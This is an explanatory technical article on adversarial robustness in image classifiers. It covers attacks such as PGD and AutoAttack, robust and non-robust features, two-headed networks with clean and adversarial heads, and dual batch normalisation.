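# Two-headed and multi-head networks for separating robust and non-robust features in image classifiers

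## Adversarial examples, robust features and non-robust features

A two-headed image classifier is a neural network that makes two predictions for every image. Most of its layers form a shared backbone, which turns the pixels into internal features. Two smaller sets of layers, called heads, each turn those features into a score for every class. In work on adversarial robustness, a clean head learns from ordinary images, and an adversarial head learns from images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. This training is meant to lead the clean head to use features that such changes can flip, and the adversarial head to use features that survive them.

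### Attacks within a budget

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an attacker could switch a network's prediction at will by making an imperceptible change to the image. The changed image often misled other networks too, even ones with a different number of layers or different training data. The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It shows a photograph of a panda that the classifier GoogLeNet labels a gibbon after pixel changes about the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

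Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples using a linear classifier, which multiplies each of *n* pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every value by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average absolute value of the weights. Each change is tiny, but together they can have a large effect because an image has thousands of pixel values. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

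The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. Researchers mainly measure it with two norms. The ℓ∞ norm caps the change to each pixel value separately, so at a budget of 8/255, no colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 moves by more than 8. The ℓ2 norm caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker may alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 cannot be compared directly with accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Both budgets only approximate the condition that a person would still see the same thing. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reported that people also misclassified much of the attacked data that a record-setting network got wrong, so perfect robust accuracy at the usual budget is probably the wrong target.

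The simplest attack takes one step of size ε up the gradient of the classifier's loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack at the centre of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), takes several smaller ones:

1. Start from the clean image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute, for every pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss.
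3. Move every value by a fixed step *s* in that direction.
4. Pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge, then return to step 2.

In symbols, with θ for the network's weights, *y* for the correct label and Π for the pull back into the budget:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + s\cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

PGD-10 takes ten such steps. An attacker who wants one particular wrong class instead takes steps that reduce the loss for that class. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, describes this for the one-step attack.

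Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under a specified attack. The choice of attack matters because a weak attack makes a weak defence look good. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that it nearly always reached about the same loss. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but this turned out to be too optimistic for defences in general. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two causes of failure in PGD. A fixed step size can leave it stuck, and the usual cross-entropy loss has almost no gradient for the attack to follow when the classifier is extremely confident.

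Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other using a loss that does not change when the network's scores are scaled up. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. AutoAttack counts as successful on an image if any of the four succeeds. On one defence for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack alone and 40.22% under the full set. For 48 of 49 non-random defended models, Croce and Hein measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test.

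### Training against the attack

Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss on clean images small. Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the objective. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where Δ is the set of changes within the budget. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice each training step runs PGD against the current network on a batch of images, then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their correct labels. The theorem that would justify this shortcut assumes a smoother network and an exact inner maximum, neither of which holds, but the adversarial loss falls steadily all the same. Size matters more than in standard training. Small networks that could classify clean images well collapsed,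 under adversarial training, into predicting a single class for everything. A design that asks one backbone to serve two heads has reason to take note of that.

Co-training keeps the clean images in the objective as well. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the weighted sum, using their one-step attack to produce the perturbed image. With a general attack it reads

$$L_{\text{co}} = \alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, \max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

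Setting α to 1 gives standard training and setting it to 0 gives adversarial training. The experiments used 0.5 throughout. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, co-training cut the error rate under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

A common variant, TRADES, replaces the second term. As *SORA* (2026) writes it out, the network minimises the clean loss plus a penalty on the gap between its own outputs for the clean and the perturbed image:

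$$L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\Delta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β is usually 6 on CIFAR-10. The penalty encourages consistent predictions without using the label, so only the first term encourages correct ones.

### Features as functions of the image

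*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes an explanation for why small changes to an image can fool a classifier, and it is the source of the terms used to describe two-headed networks. It defines a feature as any function *f* that takes an image and returns a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. It then gives three definitions for the case of two classes, labelled *y* = −1 and *y* = +1.

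A feature is **ρ-useful**, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho$$

A useful feature is **γ-robustly useful**, for some γ > 0, if the correlation survives the worst change within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A **useful, non-robust feature** is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. The attacker can make its correlation with the label negative.

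*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) describes a toy problem simple enough to check these by hand. Each input has one strong coordinate, which equals the label *y* 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has many weak coordinates, say 10,000, each of which is random noise with mean 0.03*y* and variance one. The strong coordinate has a usefulness of 0.90. Each weak coordinate has a usefulness of only 0.03, but the average of all 10,000 predicts the label more than 99% of the time and, once rescaled, has a usefulness of about 0.95. If an attacker can shift every coordinate by up to 0.06, the strong coordinate's usefulness drops from 0.90 to 0.84, so it stays useful. The usefulness of the rescaled average, which was the better predictor, drops from 0.95 to −0.95, so it now predicts the wrong class almost every time.

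Under these definitions, a feature is any function that maps an image to a number. A single unit's activation is a feature, but so is any combination of units' activations, and so is a function that no network computes. Whether a feature is robust depends on the function, the data and the budget, so the same function can be robust at a small budget and non-robust at a larger one. The distinction is also coarse, since a feature whose correlation with the label falls from 0.9 to 0.01 under attack still counts as robust.

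On this account, a classifier can be vulnerable to adversarial examples even when its training has worked as intended. Standard training favours any feature that helps predict the label, including non-robust features that small perturbations can alter. Adversarial training penalises reliance on these non-robust features.

### Two experiments with altered training sets

Features are abstract functions that cannot be edited directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network to edit images instead. Their first experiment tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They used the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network, which feeds the final linear classifier. For each training image, they chose a second training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced activations in that layer similar to those of the first. They added the adjusted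 image to a new training set with the first image's label. Whatever remained of the second image was unrelated to that label and could not help predict it, so only the features that the robust network responds to should remain useful.

They then trained a new network on these "robustified" images in the ordinary way, with no attacks, and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they built a second set of images using the same procedure with a standard network.

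| Training images and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, standard training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified, standard training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control set, standard training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The experiment was meant to show that vulnerability depends on the data as well as on the training method. The same standard training produces a fragile network on one set of images and a partly robust network on another. At the larger perturbation budget, the new network had less than a third of the robust accuracy of the network used to construct its training set, and that earlier network had itself needed adversarial training.

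The second experiment tested the opposite claim, that non-robust features alone are enough for classification. For each image, Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class and ran a 100-step PGD attack, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to push a standard network towards that class. They then relabelled the perturbed image with the target class. To a person, the new training set would look mislabelled throughout, with a dog labelled "cat", for example. If adversarial perturbations were meaningless quirks of one network, a second network trained on this set would learn nothing that helped it classify normal images.

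With targets chosen at random, a new network trained on the perturbed images reached 63.3% accuracy on the original, correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test set, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, the target was always the next class in the list, so each class's robust features were consistently paired with the wrong label. A network that relied on those features would fail on normal images, but accuracy was still 43.7%. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that random targets allow some "robust feature leakage", which is partly why the harder version exists. A control supports the view that the networks learned from non-robust features. When an adversarially trained network guided the perturbations in the fixed-target version, accuracy on the normal test set fell to 5.8%, and the new network predicted the shifted labels on 65.5%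 of test images because it had learned from the robust features.

The relabelling result also deals with a gap in the definitions. The sum of a useful robust feature and a large amount of fragile noise can qualify as "useful, non-robust", although all its predictive power is robust. An attack on such a feature would change only the noise, so a network trained on the relabelled images would not generalise.

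Engstrom and colleagues added that adversarial examples can also arise from defects in a model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in any general sense. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are entangled with robust ones, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use no feature of the data from those that do. A more basic limit for two-headed networks is that both experiments sorted features into separate training sets and trained a separate network on each, rather than separating the two kinds within one model.

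### The accuracy cost and the second head

If non-robust features help on clean images, a network that gives them up should lose clean accuracy, and it does. The larger CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with standard training. With adversarial training, it scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps at 8/255. Tsipras and colleagues found that mixing clean images into the training batches did not remove the loss. They also proved that, in a toy problem, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, because it can exceed 95% clean accuracy only by relying on the weak coordinates. The theorem is specific to that data distribution, though. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar distribution for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training does not find it.

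The gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard models has narrowed on real benchmarks but not closed. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models with standard models of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models lost an average of 7.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, both at 8/255, and 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255. About half of the architecture matches were approximate; with exact matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 drops to 14.0 points. Researchers continue to propose training methods aimed at this trade-off, such as the one in *Robust Alignment* (2026).

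Among the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 in Bunzel's comparison, a hybrid of a robust and a non-robust classifier came closest to the best standard classifier, trailing it by 4.3 points. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier system from the same line of work, which mixes the output probabilities of a standard and a robust network. On CIFAR-100, it reached 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was ten points above that of every robust model then on the public leaderboard. Bai and colleagues say they were motivated by practitioners avoiding robust classifiers because the loss of clean accuracy is too severe.

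Such a mixture needs two complete networks. The obvious economy is to share most of the layers and duplicate only the end. In the basic two-headed network, an image *x* enters the backbone *h*, which returns a list of numbers *h*(*x*). The clean head *c* and the adversarial head *a* both read that list, and each returns its own class scores. Training feeds the network a clean copy and a perturbed copy of every image and minimises the co-training loss with one change, that each term now has its own head:

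$$\alpha\, L\big(c(h(x)), y\big) + (1-\alpha)\, \max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(a(h(x+\delta)), y\big)$$

The clean loss updates the clean head, the adversarial loss updates the adversarial head, and both losses update the shared backbone. Any trade-off between the two losses is therefore confined to the backbone. At test time, both heads return a prediction for any image, attacked or not, so the designer has to choose between the predictions or combine them.

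A non-robust feature can lower the clean loss but raise the adversarial loss, so training tends to penalize the adversarial head for relying on it. A robust feature can lower both losses, and nothing in the basic objective penalizes the clean head for using it.

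## What it would mean for two heads to carry separate features

A claim that the two heads use different features therefore needs evidence of its own. The claim is also ambiguous. "Separate features" can mean any of four things, each more demanding than the last:

1. Different robustness: under the same attack, one head is more accurate than the other.
2. Different functions: the heads also base their predictions on different functions of the image.
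3. Different locations: the backbone also holds those functions in different units, or in different directions. A direction is a weighted sum of units' activations, so many directions can run through the same units.
4. Independent removal: deleting what one head reads from the backbone also leaves the other head working as before, and vice versa.

How much two heads differ in robust accuracy is a separate question from whether they share weights. In *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) built a model with two encoders, one meant for robust features and one for non-robust features. They subtracted the robust accuracy of the non-robust route from that of the robust route, and took a larger gap to mean better disentanglement. On CIFAR-10, under an ℓ2 attack, their best model had a gap of 77.2 points. A standard network paired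 with an adversarially trained one had a gap of only 50.2 points, even though the two networks shared no weights.

### A worked example

Tsipras and colleagues' toy problem shows how misleading the gap can be. To keep the arithmetic short, this version uses fewer weak features than the one described earlier and makes each one stronger. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Feature $x_1$ equals *y* with probability 0.9 and −*y* otherwise. There are also 100 weak features, which are independent and normal, each with mean 0.3*y* and variance 1, and *m* is their average. The attacker may shift each feature by up to 0.6.

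By symmetry, we need only consider *y* = +1, where a rule is right if the quantity inside sign( ) is positive. A normal variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ is positive with probability Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Averaging a hundred independent features cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, so *m* has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1, and the rule sign(*m*) is right with probability Φ(3), or 99.9%. An attacker who lowers every weak feature by 0.6 moves the mean of *m* to −0.3, and accuracy drops to Φ(−3), or 0.1%. The same attack moves $x_1$ from 1 to 0.4, or from −1 to −1.6. Neither change flips its sign, so sign($x_1$) is right 90% of the time with or without the attack.

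Now take two heads that both read both features. The first computes sign($x_1 + 10m$). Since 10*m* has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the sum has mean 4 when $x_1$ is right and mean 2 when it is wrong. The attack lowers the sum by 0.6 + 6 = 6.6:

$$\text{clean: } 0.9\,\Phi(4) + 0.1\,\Phi(2) \approx 99.8\% \qquad \text{attacked: } 0.9\,\Phi(-2.6) + 0.1\,\Phi(-4.6) \approx 0.4\%$$

The second head computes sign($x_1 + m$). Its sum has mean 1.3 or −0.7, with standard deviation 0.1, and the attack lowers it by 1.2:

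$$\text{clean: } 0.9\,\Phi(13) + 0.1\,\Phi(-7) \approx 90\% \qquad \text{attacked: } 0.9\,\Phi(1) + 0.1\,\Phi(-19) \approx 76\%$$

| Rule | Features it reads | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign(*m*) | weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| sign($x_1$) | $x_1$ | 90% | 90% |
| sign($x_1 + 10m$) | both | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| sign($x_1 + m$) | both | 90% | 76% |

The last two heads differ only in their weight on *m*, yet their robust accuracy differs by about 75 points. A gap in robust accuracy therefore does not establish that two heads use separate features.

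The clean head's low score under attack is particularly uninformative. Tsipras and colleagues proved that robust accuracy is at most δ*p*/(1 − *p*), where δ is the clean error and *p* is the probability that $x_1$ is right. Here that limit is 9δ, so a head that errs on 0.23% of clean inputs, as sign($x_1 + 10m$) does, can get at most about 2% right under attack, whether or not it also uses the robust feature.

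These heads are hand-built, but training might in principle produce the same separation. It probably would for the adversarial head. Tsipras and colleagues showed, for a linear classifier and slightly stronger weak features, that minimising the adversarial loss yields a rule with accuracy *p* both with and without an attack, the same as sign($x_1$). But training for clean accuracy rewards the clean head for using $x_1$ as well as *m*. By Bayes' rule, the most accurate clean classifier in the worked example is roughly sign($x_1 + 27m$), which has an error rate of 0.08%, compared with 0.13% for sign(*m*).

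That reward can be much larger. In a variant from Wang and colleagues, seven features each match the label 80% of the time, and an attacker can flip four of them. A majority vote of all seven is right 96.7% of the time, while a vote of the four non-robust features is right 89.6% of the time, with ties broken at random. (The paper gives 94.4% for the full vote because its calculation omits a factor.) Restricting the clean head to non-robust features would therefore lower its clean accuracy by about seven points in this example.

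### Two ways to build a useful, non-robust feature

What would the clean head's own share of the features look like? Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked this out for linear features, which are weighted sums $a^\top x$ of the inputs, centred and divided by their standard deviation $\|a\|_\Sigma$. For these, usefulness under attack splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

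The first term is the feature's ordinary usefulness, and the second is the most the attacker can take away from it. When the budget caps the change to each input separately, $\|a\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute weights. A feature is fragile if its weights are large compared with how much the feature naturally varies.

Goh applied this to telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, using the singular vectors of the data as features. High-frequency features were both less useful and less robust, and no features seemed to be useful but non-robust. Such features could still be built by combining the others in two ways.

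One kind of useful, non-robust feature is an ensemble of many weak, fragile features, such as the average *m*. The other comes from contamination, in which a robust, useful feature is mixed with a fragile, useless one. In the worked example, we can add an input *n* that is pure noise with standard deviation 0.1 and form the feature $x_1 + 3n$. Its usefulness is 0.77 on clean inputs and −1.53 under attack, so it meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. The rule sign($x_1 + 3n$) scores 90% on clean inputs, the same as sign($x_1$), because the noise is almost never large enough to change the sign. But the attacker can lower the sum by 2.4, which reduces accuracy to almost zero.

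Suppose the clean head is sign($x_1 + 3n$) and the adversarial head is sign($x_1$). Their robust accuracies differ by 90 points, as much as those of sign($m$) and sign($x_1$), which use separate features. Yet both heads in the supposed pair get all their information about the label from $x_1$.

With an ensemble, the two heads can carry separate features, with the clean head taking *m* and the adversarial head taking $x_1$. But the non-robust feature is spread over a hundred inputs, and deleting any one of them leaves the accuracy of sign(*m*) at 99.9%, so a search for a single responsible unit would find nothing. The heads cannot divide a contaminated feature in this way, and removing the noise would turn the clean head into a second robust head.

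Goh said that finding a definition that tells the two cases apart was an open problem. Ilyas and colleagues agreed in their reply, but pointed out that contamination cannot explain the result of their relabelling experiment, for the reason given earlier. Later work has tried to specify more precisely which functions count. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) takes features from a kernel that approximates the network and sorts them into robust and non-robust. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* uses a stricter standard for usefulness, based on whether a network can learn good representations from non-robust features alone.

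A head can also be fragile without using any non-robust feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* describes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. One test used adversarial examples that fooled one network but not separately trained copies of it. The network classified 86% of them correctly after random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, compared with about 5% of ordinary PGD examples. Some of the gap between two heads may therefore come from blind spots that adversarial training has removed from one of them.

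### From functions to places in the backbone

Even when two heads depend on different functions, those functions may respond to the same part of the image. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, a feature responds to a "pattern", meaning a set of images that share something. A robust feature might respond to a whole dog and a non-robust one to small details of its nose. An edit that removed the dog would then remove what both features respond to.

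Overlap can also arise inside the backbone. Suppose the backbone has two units, one holding $x_1 + m$ and the other holding $m$. The clean head reads the second unit, and the adversarial head subtracts the second from the first to recover $x_1$. The heads are separate in the sense that they compute different functions from different directions, but both use the second unit. Setting that unit to zero reduces the clean head to chance accuracy, as intended, but the adversarial head then receives $x_1 + m$ instead of $x_1$, and its robust accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. Subtracting $m$ from both units would have preserved the adversarial head's accuracy, but that requires knowing how the units mix the two features.

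Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) distinguish three levels of separation in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. Two functions may occupy different units, become separate after a rotation of the activations, or become separate only after a more general invertible linear map. The two-unit example needs the more general map. Their criterion is double dissociation, a concept from neuroscience in which removing one part impairs one function and spares the other, and removing a second part does the reverse. In recurrent networks with a smooth activation function, trained on several cognitive tasks, an index of double dissociation was 0.00 for individual units, 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a general linear map. They found a similar ordering for content and style in image models, but in that experiment they compared which images each subspace grouped together and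 did not test how removal affected behaviour. Neither experiment involved robust and non-robust features, but they show that finding no specialised units is weak evidence against separation.

Scoring each head only on the task it was trained for can suggest a double dissociation even when both heads read both features. In the worked example, deleting *m* cuts the clean accuracy of the first head, sign($x_1 + 10m$), from 99.8% to 90%, but raises the robust accuracy of the second head, sign($x_1 + m$), from 76% to 90%. Deleting $x_1$ leaves the first head's clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 99.9%, but ruins the second head's robust accuracy. A stricter check would compare each head's predictions before and after the removal, on both clean and attacked inputs.

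Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) point out in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* that two computations may share units but use different weights, because units can act as mere wires. They also distinguish two questions: whether a set of weights is enough for task A but not for task B, and whether only A needs it. To answer the second, they delete the weights that A uses and check whether B still works. When a feedforward network had to add two pairs of numbers, deleting the weights for the first sum left it 94% accurate on the second and about 20% on the first. The network had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights, so separate weights don't prove that two heads do different kinds of work. Mostly shared weights can also produce very different behaviour. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) reports robust accuracy of about 51% or zero depending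 only on which learned scales and offsets the normalisation layers use.

A backbone may also hold too many features for one to be removed without disturbing others. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained small networks to compress 100 input features into 20 hidden dimensions and then reconstruct them. A network that keeps all 100 cannot give each a direction at right angles to the rest, so deleting one affects others. Elimadi made 30 features strong to represent robust features and 70 weak to represent non-robust ones. When trained on an equal mix of clean and adversarial loss, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every setting tested, while a standard network kept all 100 at two of the four settings. The strong features were thirty times larger, which makes this exact split less surprising. If a shared backbone did the same, the clean head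 would have no non-robust features left to read. However, a separate clean head does add training pressure to keep them, which Elimadi's single-output network lacked.

### What each use requires

The modes of a switchable classifier need to differ in robustness, but they can share features, since users care about the accuracy of each mode. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (2020) lets users adjust one trained model toward higher clean accuracy or higher robust accuracy without retraining. *SOLAR* (2025) gives each sub-network of such a model its own output head, so the sub-networks no longer compete for a single output layer.

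A detector that flags an image when the heads disagree needs heads that compute different functions, because an attack that fools the clean head must not also fool the adversarial head. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) compares a classifier with a second model, deliberately trained in a very different way so that attacks would rarely transfer between them. In the worked example, an attacker can make both heads wrong, and so avoid detection, on 10% of inputs when the heads are sign(*m*) and sign($x_1$). This rises to 24% when they are sign($x_1 + 10m$) and sign($x_1 + m$), which both depend on $x_1$ and *m*. Either pair of heads would also raise a false alarm on about 10% of clean inputs.

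Wang and colleagues' disagreement rule classified 68.8% of an equal mix of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and the attacks were not designed to evade it. Detecting attacks is likely to be hard for any method. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust at budget ε can be converted into a classifier robust at ε/2, though one too slow to use. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. A strong detection result from two heads should also be checked by working out how robust a classifier it would imply.

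An explanation of the model can require all four kinds of separation, depending on its claims. "The clean head relies on fragile texture" is a claim about functions. "These directions hold the fragile texture" adds a claim about location, and "deleting these directions makes the model robust without losing anything else" requires that the features can be removed independently. The adversarial head may be easier for people to interpret, but interpreting it does not necessarily explain the clean head. Ilyas and colleagues argue that no explanation of a model can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as the model relies on non-robust features.

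## Heads on a fully shared backbone

A two-headed network adds the fewest weights when its heads share every layer except the last. Each head is a single linear layer, which multiplies the backbone's final features by a table of weights to get one score per class. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11.2 million weights, and a second linear head for ten classes adds about 5,000.

Other designs also share the output layer and keep two copies of only a small set of parameters inside the network. One copy is trained on clean images and the other on adversarial images, which gives the network a clean mode and an adversarial mode. These mode-specific parameters often make up less than 1% of the network.

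Two linear heads on a fully shared backbone use the same features. If the backbone contains mode-specific parameters, the features change with the mode, so computing both predictions takes two passes through the network. A direction that represents one feature in the clean mode may also represent something else in the adversarial mode.

### Batch normalisation

Research on these designs grew out of a problem with batch normalisation, a layer that keeps the numbers inside a network on a steady scale. It works on one channel at a time, a channel being the output of one filter, and it has two steps:

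$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad z = g\,\hat{x} + b$$

The first step subtracts the channel's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ, which are called the layer's statistics. During training, the layer computes these statistics from the current batch of images and keeps a running average to use at test time. The second step multiplies by a scale *g* and adds an offset *b*, which the network learns by gradient descent. The statistics only describe the data, whereas training can set the scale and offset to whatever values lower the loss. For example, a scale of zero stops a channel from passing on any information about the image.

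In co-training, the batch normalisation statistics may come from a mixture of clean and adversarial images. Dual batch normalisation avoids this by giving each kind of image its own statistics, scales and offsets, while sharing all other weights. Researchers disagreed about whether the separate statistics or the separate scales and offsets mattered.

### Two domains

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) proposed that clean and adversarial images come from two different domains, so a single set of batch-normalization statistics fits neither well. They trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, using attacks with a budget of 16/255 that each targeted a randomly chosen wrong class. Training on both clean and adversarial images gave 20.9% accuracy under a 2,000-step PGD attack, compared with 39.2% for training on adversarial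 images alone.

Dual batch normalisation seemed to confirm this. The adversarial mode reached 38.3% under attack, and the clean mode reached 79.3% on clean images, slightly better than the 78.9% from standard training. When Xie and Yuille plotted the running statistics of 20 channels, the two modes differed clearly. They also tried group normalisation, which computes its statistics within a single image and so never mixes clean and adversarial images. With it, co-training reached 39.0% under attack without dual layers. However, they noted that at a budget of 8/255, co-training with ordinary batch normalisation could still produce a robust network.

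Xie and Yuille also took a network trained only on adversarial images and retrained just its normalisation layers on clean ones. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, closing almost two-thirds of the gap to standard training. When they instead kept filters learned from clean images and retrained the normalisation layers on adversarial ones, accuracy under attack was 0%. Since only the adversarially trained filters worked reasonably well in the other mode, someone who wants to add a second mode to a finished network should probably start from an adversarially trained one.

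Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, instead used dual batch normalisation to raise clean accuracy. Their method, AdvProp, generates attacks against the adversarial mode during training and discards that mode's parameters afterwards. It raised the clean ImageNet accuracy of the large network EfficientNet-B7 from 84.5% to 85.2%. The gain was bigger, from 21.8% to 26.6%, on a version of ImageNet that removes local texture but keeps overall shapes. Sharing filters with an adversarial mode thus seems to have made the clean mode rely more on shape, as one would expect if the clean mode uses robust features whenever they are available.

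Xie and colleagues also ran both modes on clean images. The adversarial mode was less accurate than the clean mode by 3.4 points in the smallest EfficientNet and by 1.9 points in B7. They concluded that larger networks represent clean and adversarial images more similarly. The accuracy gap measures this similarity only indirectly, but it does not support the idea that extra capacity leads a network to separate the two modes further.

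### Separate scales, shared statistics

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, tested whether dual batch normalisation needs both separate statistics and separate scales and offsets. They co-trained a ResNet-50 on clean and adversarial ImageNet images, with perturbations of up to 4/255. With shared statistics but separate scales and offsets, the network reached over 34% robust accuracy, matching full dual batch normalisation. When the scales and offsets were shared too, robust accuracy fell almost to zero by the end of training.

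Rebuffi and colleagues also tested group normalisation and layer normalisation, neither of which uses batch statistics. If mixed statistics were the cause, networks using either method should have stayed robust. Instead, they lost their robustness unless they had separate scales and offsets. This contradicts Xie and Yuille's result for group normalisation. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to their attack, which succeeded if it produced any wrong class, an easier goal than producing a particular one.

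*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, by Chenshuang Zhang and colleagues, tested each half separately on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 and equal weights on the clean and adversarial losses. These are the results at 8/255:

| What the modes keep separate | Mode | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Single | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% |
| Statistics, scales and offsets | Adversarial | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% |
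| | Clean | 94.91% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Scales and offsets only | Adversarial | 81.86% | 50.99% | 44.63% |
| | Clean | 94.74% | 0.10% | 0.04% |
| Statistics only | Adversarial | 85.49% | 49.39% | 42.96% |
| | Clean | 89.22% | 49.48% | 42.95% |

Under PGD-10, the network with a single normalisation appears about as robust as the one with dual normalisation, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 7.03%, because PGD can fail where other attacks succeed. Someone who tested these designs only with PGD would conclude that co-training needs no mode-specific parameters.

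Separate scales and offsets reproduce both modes almost exactly. Separate statistics improved training, restoring most of the robustness that the single network lost, but the two modes came out much alike, with the clean mode as robust as the adversarial one. In this experiment, the distinct behaviours therefore came from the separate scales and offsets. For someone who wants one classifier and no switch, separate statistics may be the best option in the table, with 89.22% clean accuracy and 42.95% under AutoAttack. Their benefit shrinks at 16/255, where separate statistics alone give 10.64% under AutoAttack in the adversarial mode and separate scales and offsets give 23.43%.

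Zhang and colleagues then tested the two-domain hypothesis by training a network that normalised adversarial images with statistics from clean images, and clean images with statistics from adversarial ones. If each kind of image needed its own domain's statistics, accuracy should have fallen sharply. At 16/255, this crossed network scored 59.56% on clean images and 22.40% under AutoAttack, compared with 61.84% and 22.51% for the adversarial mode of ordinary dual batch normalisation.

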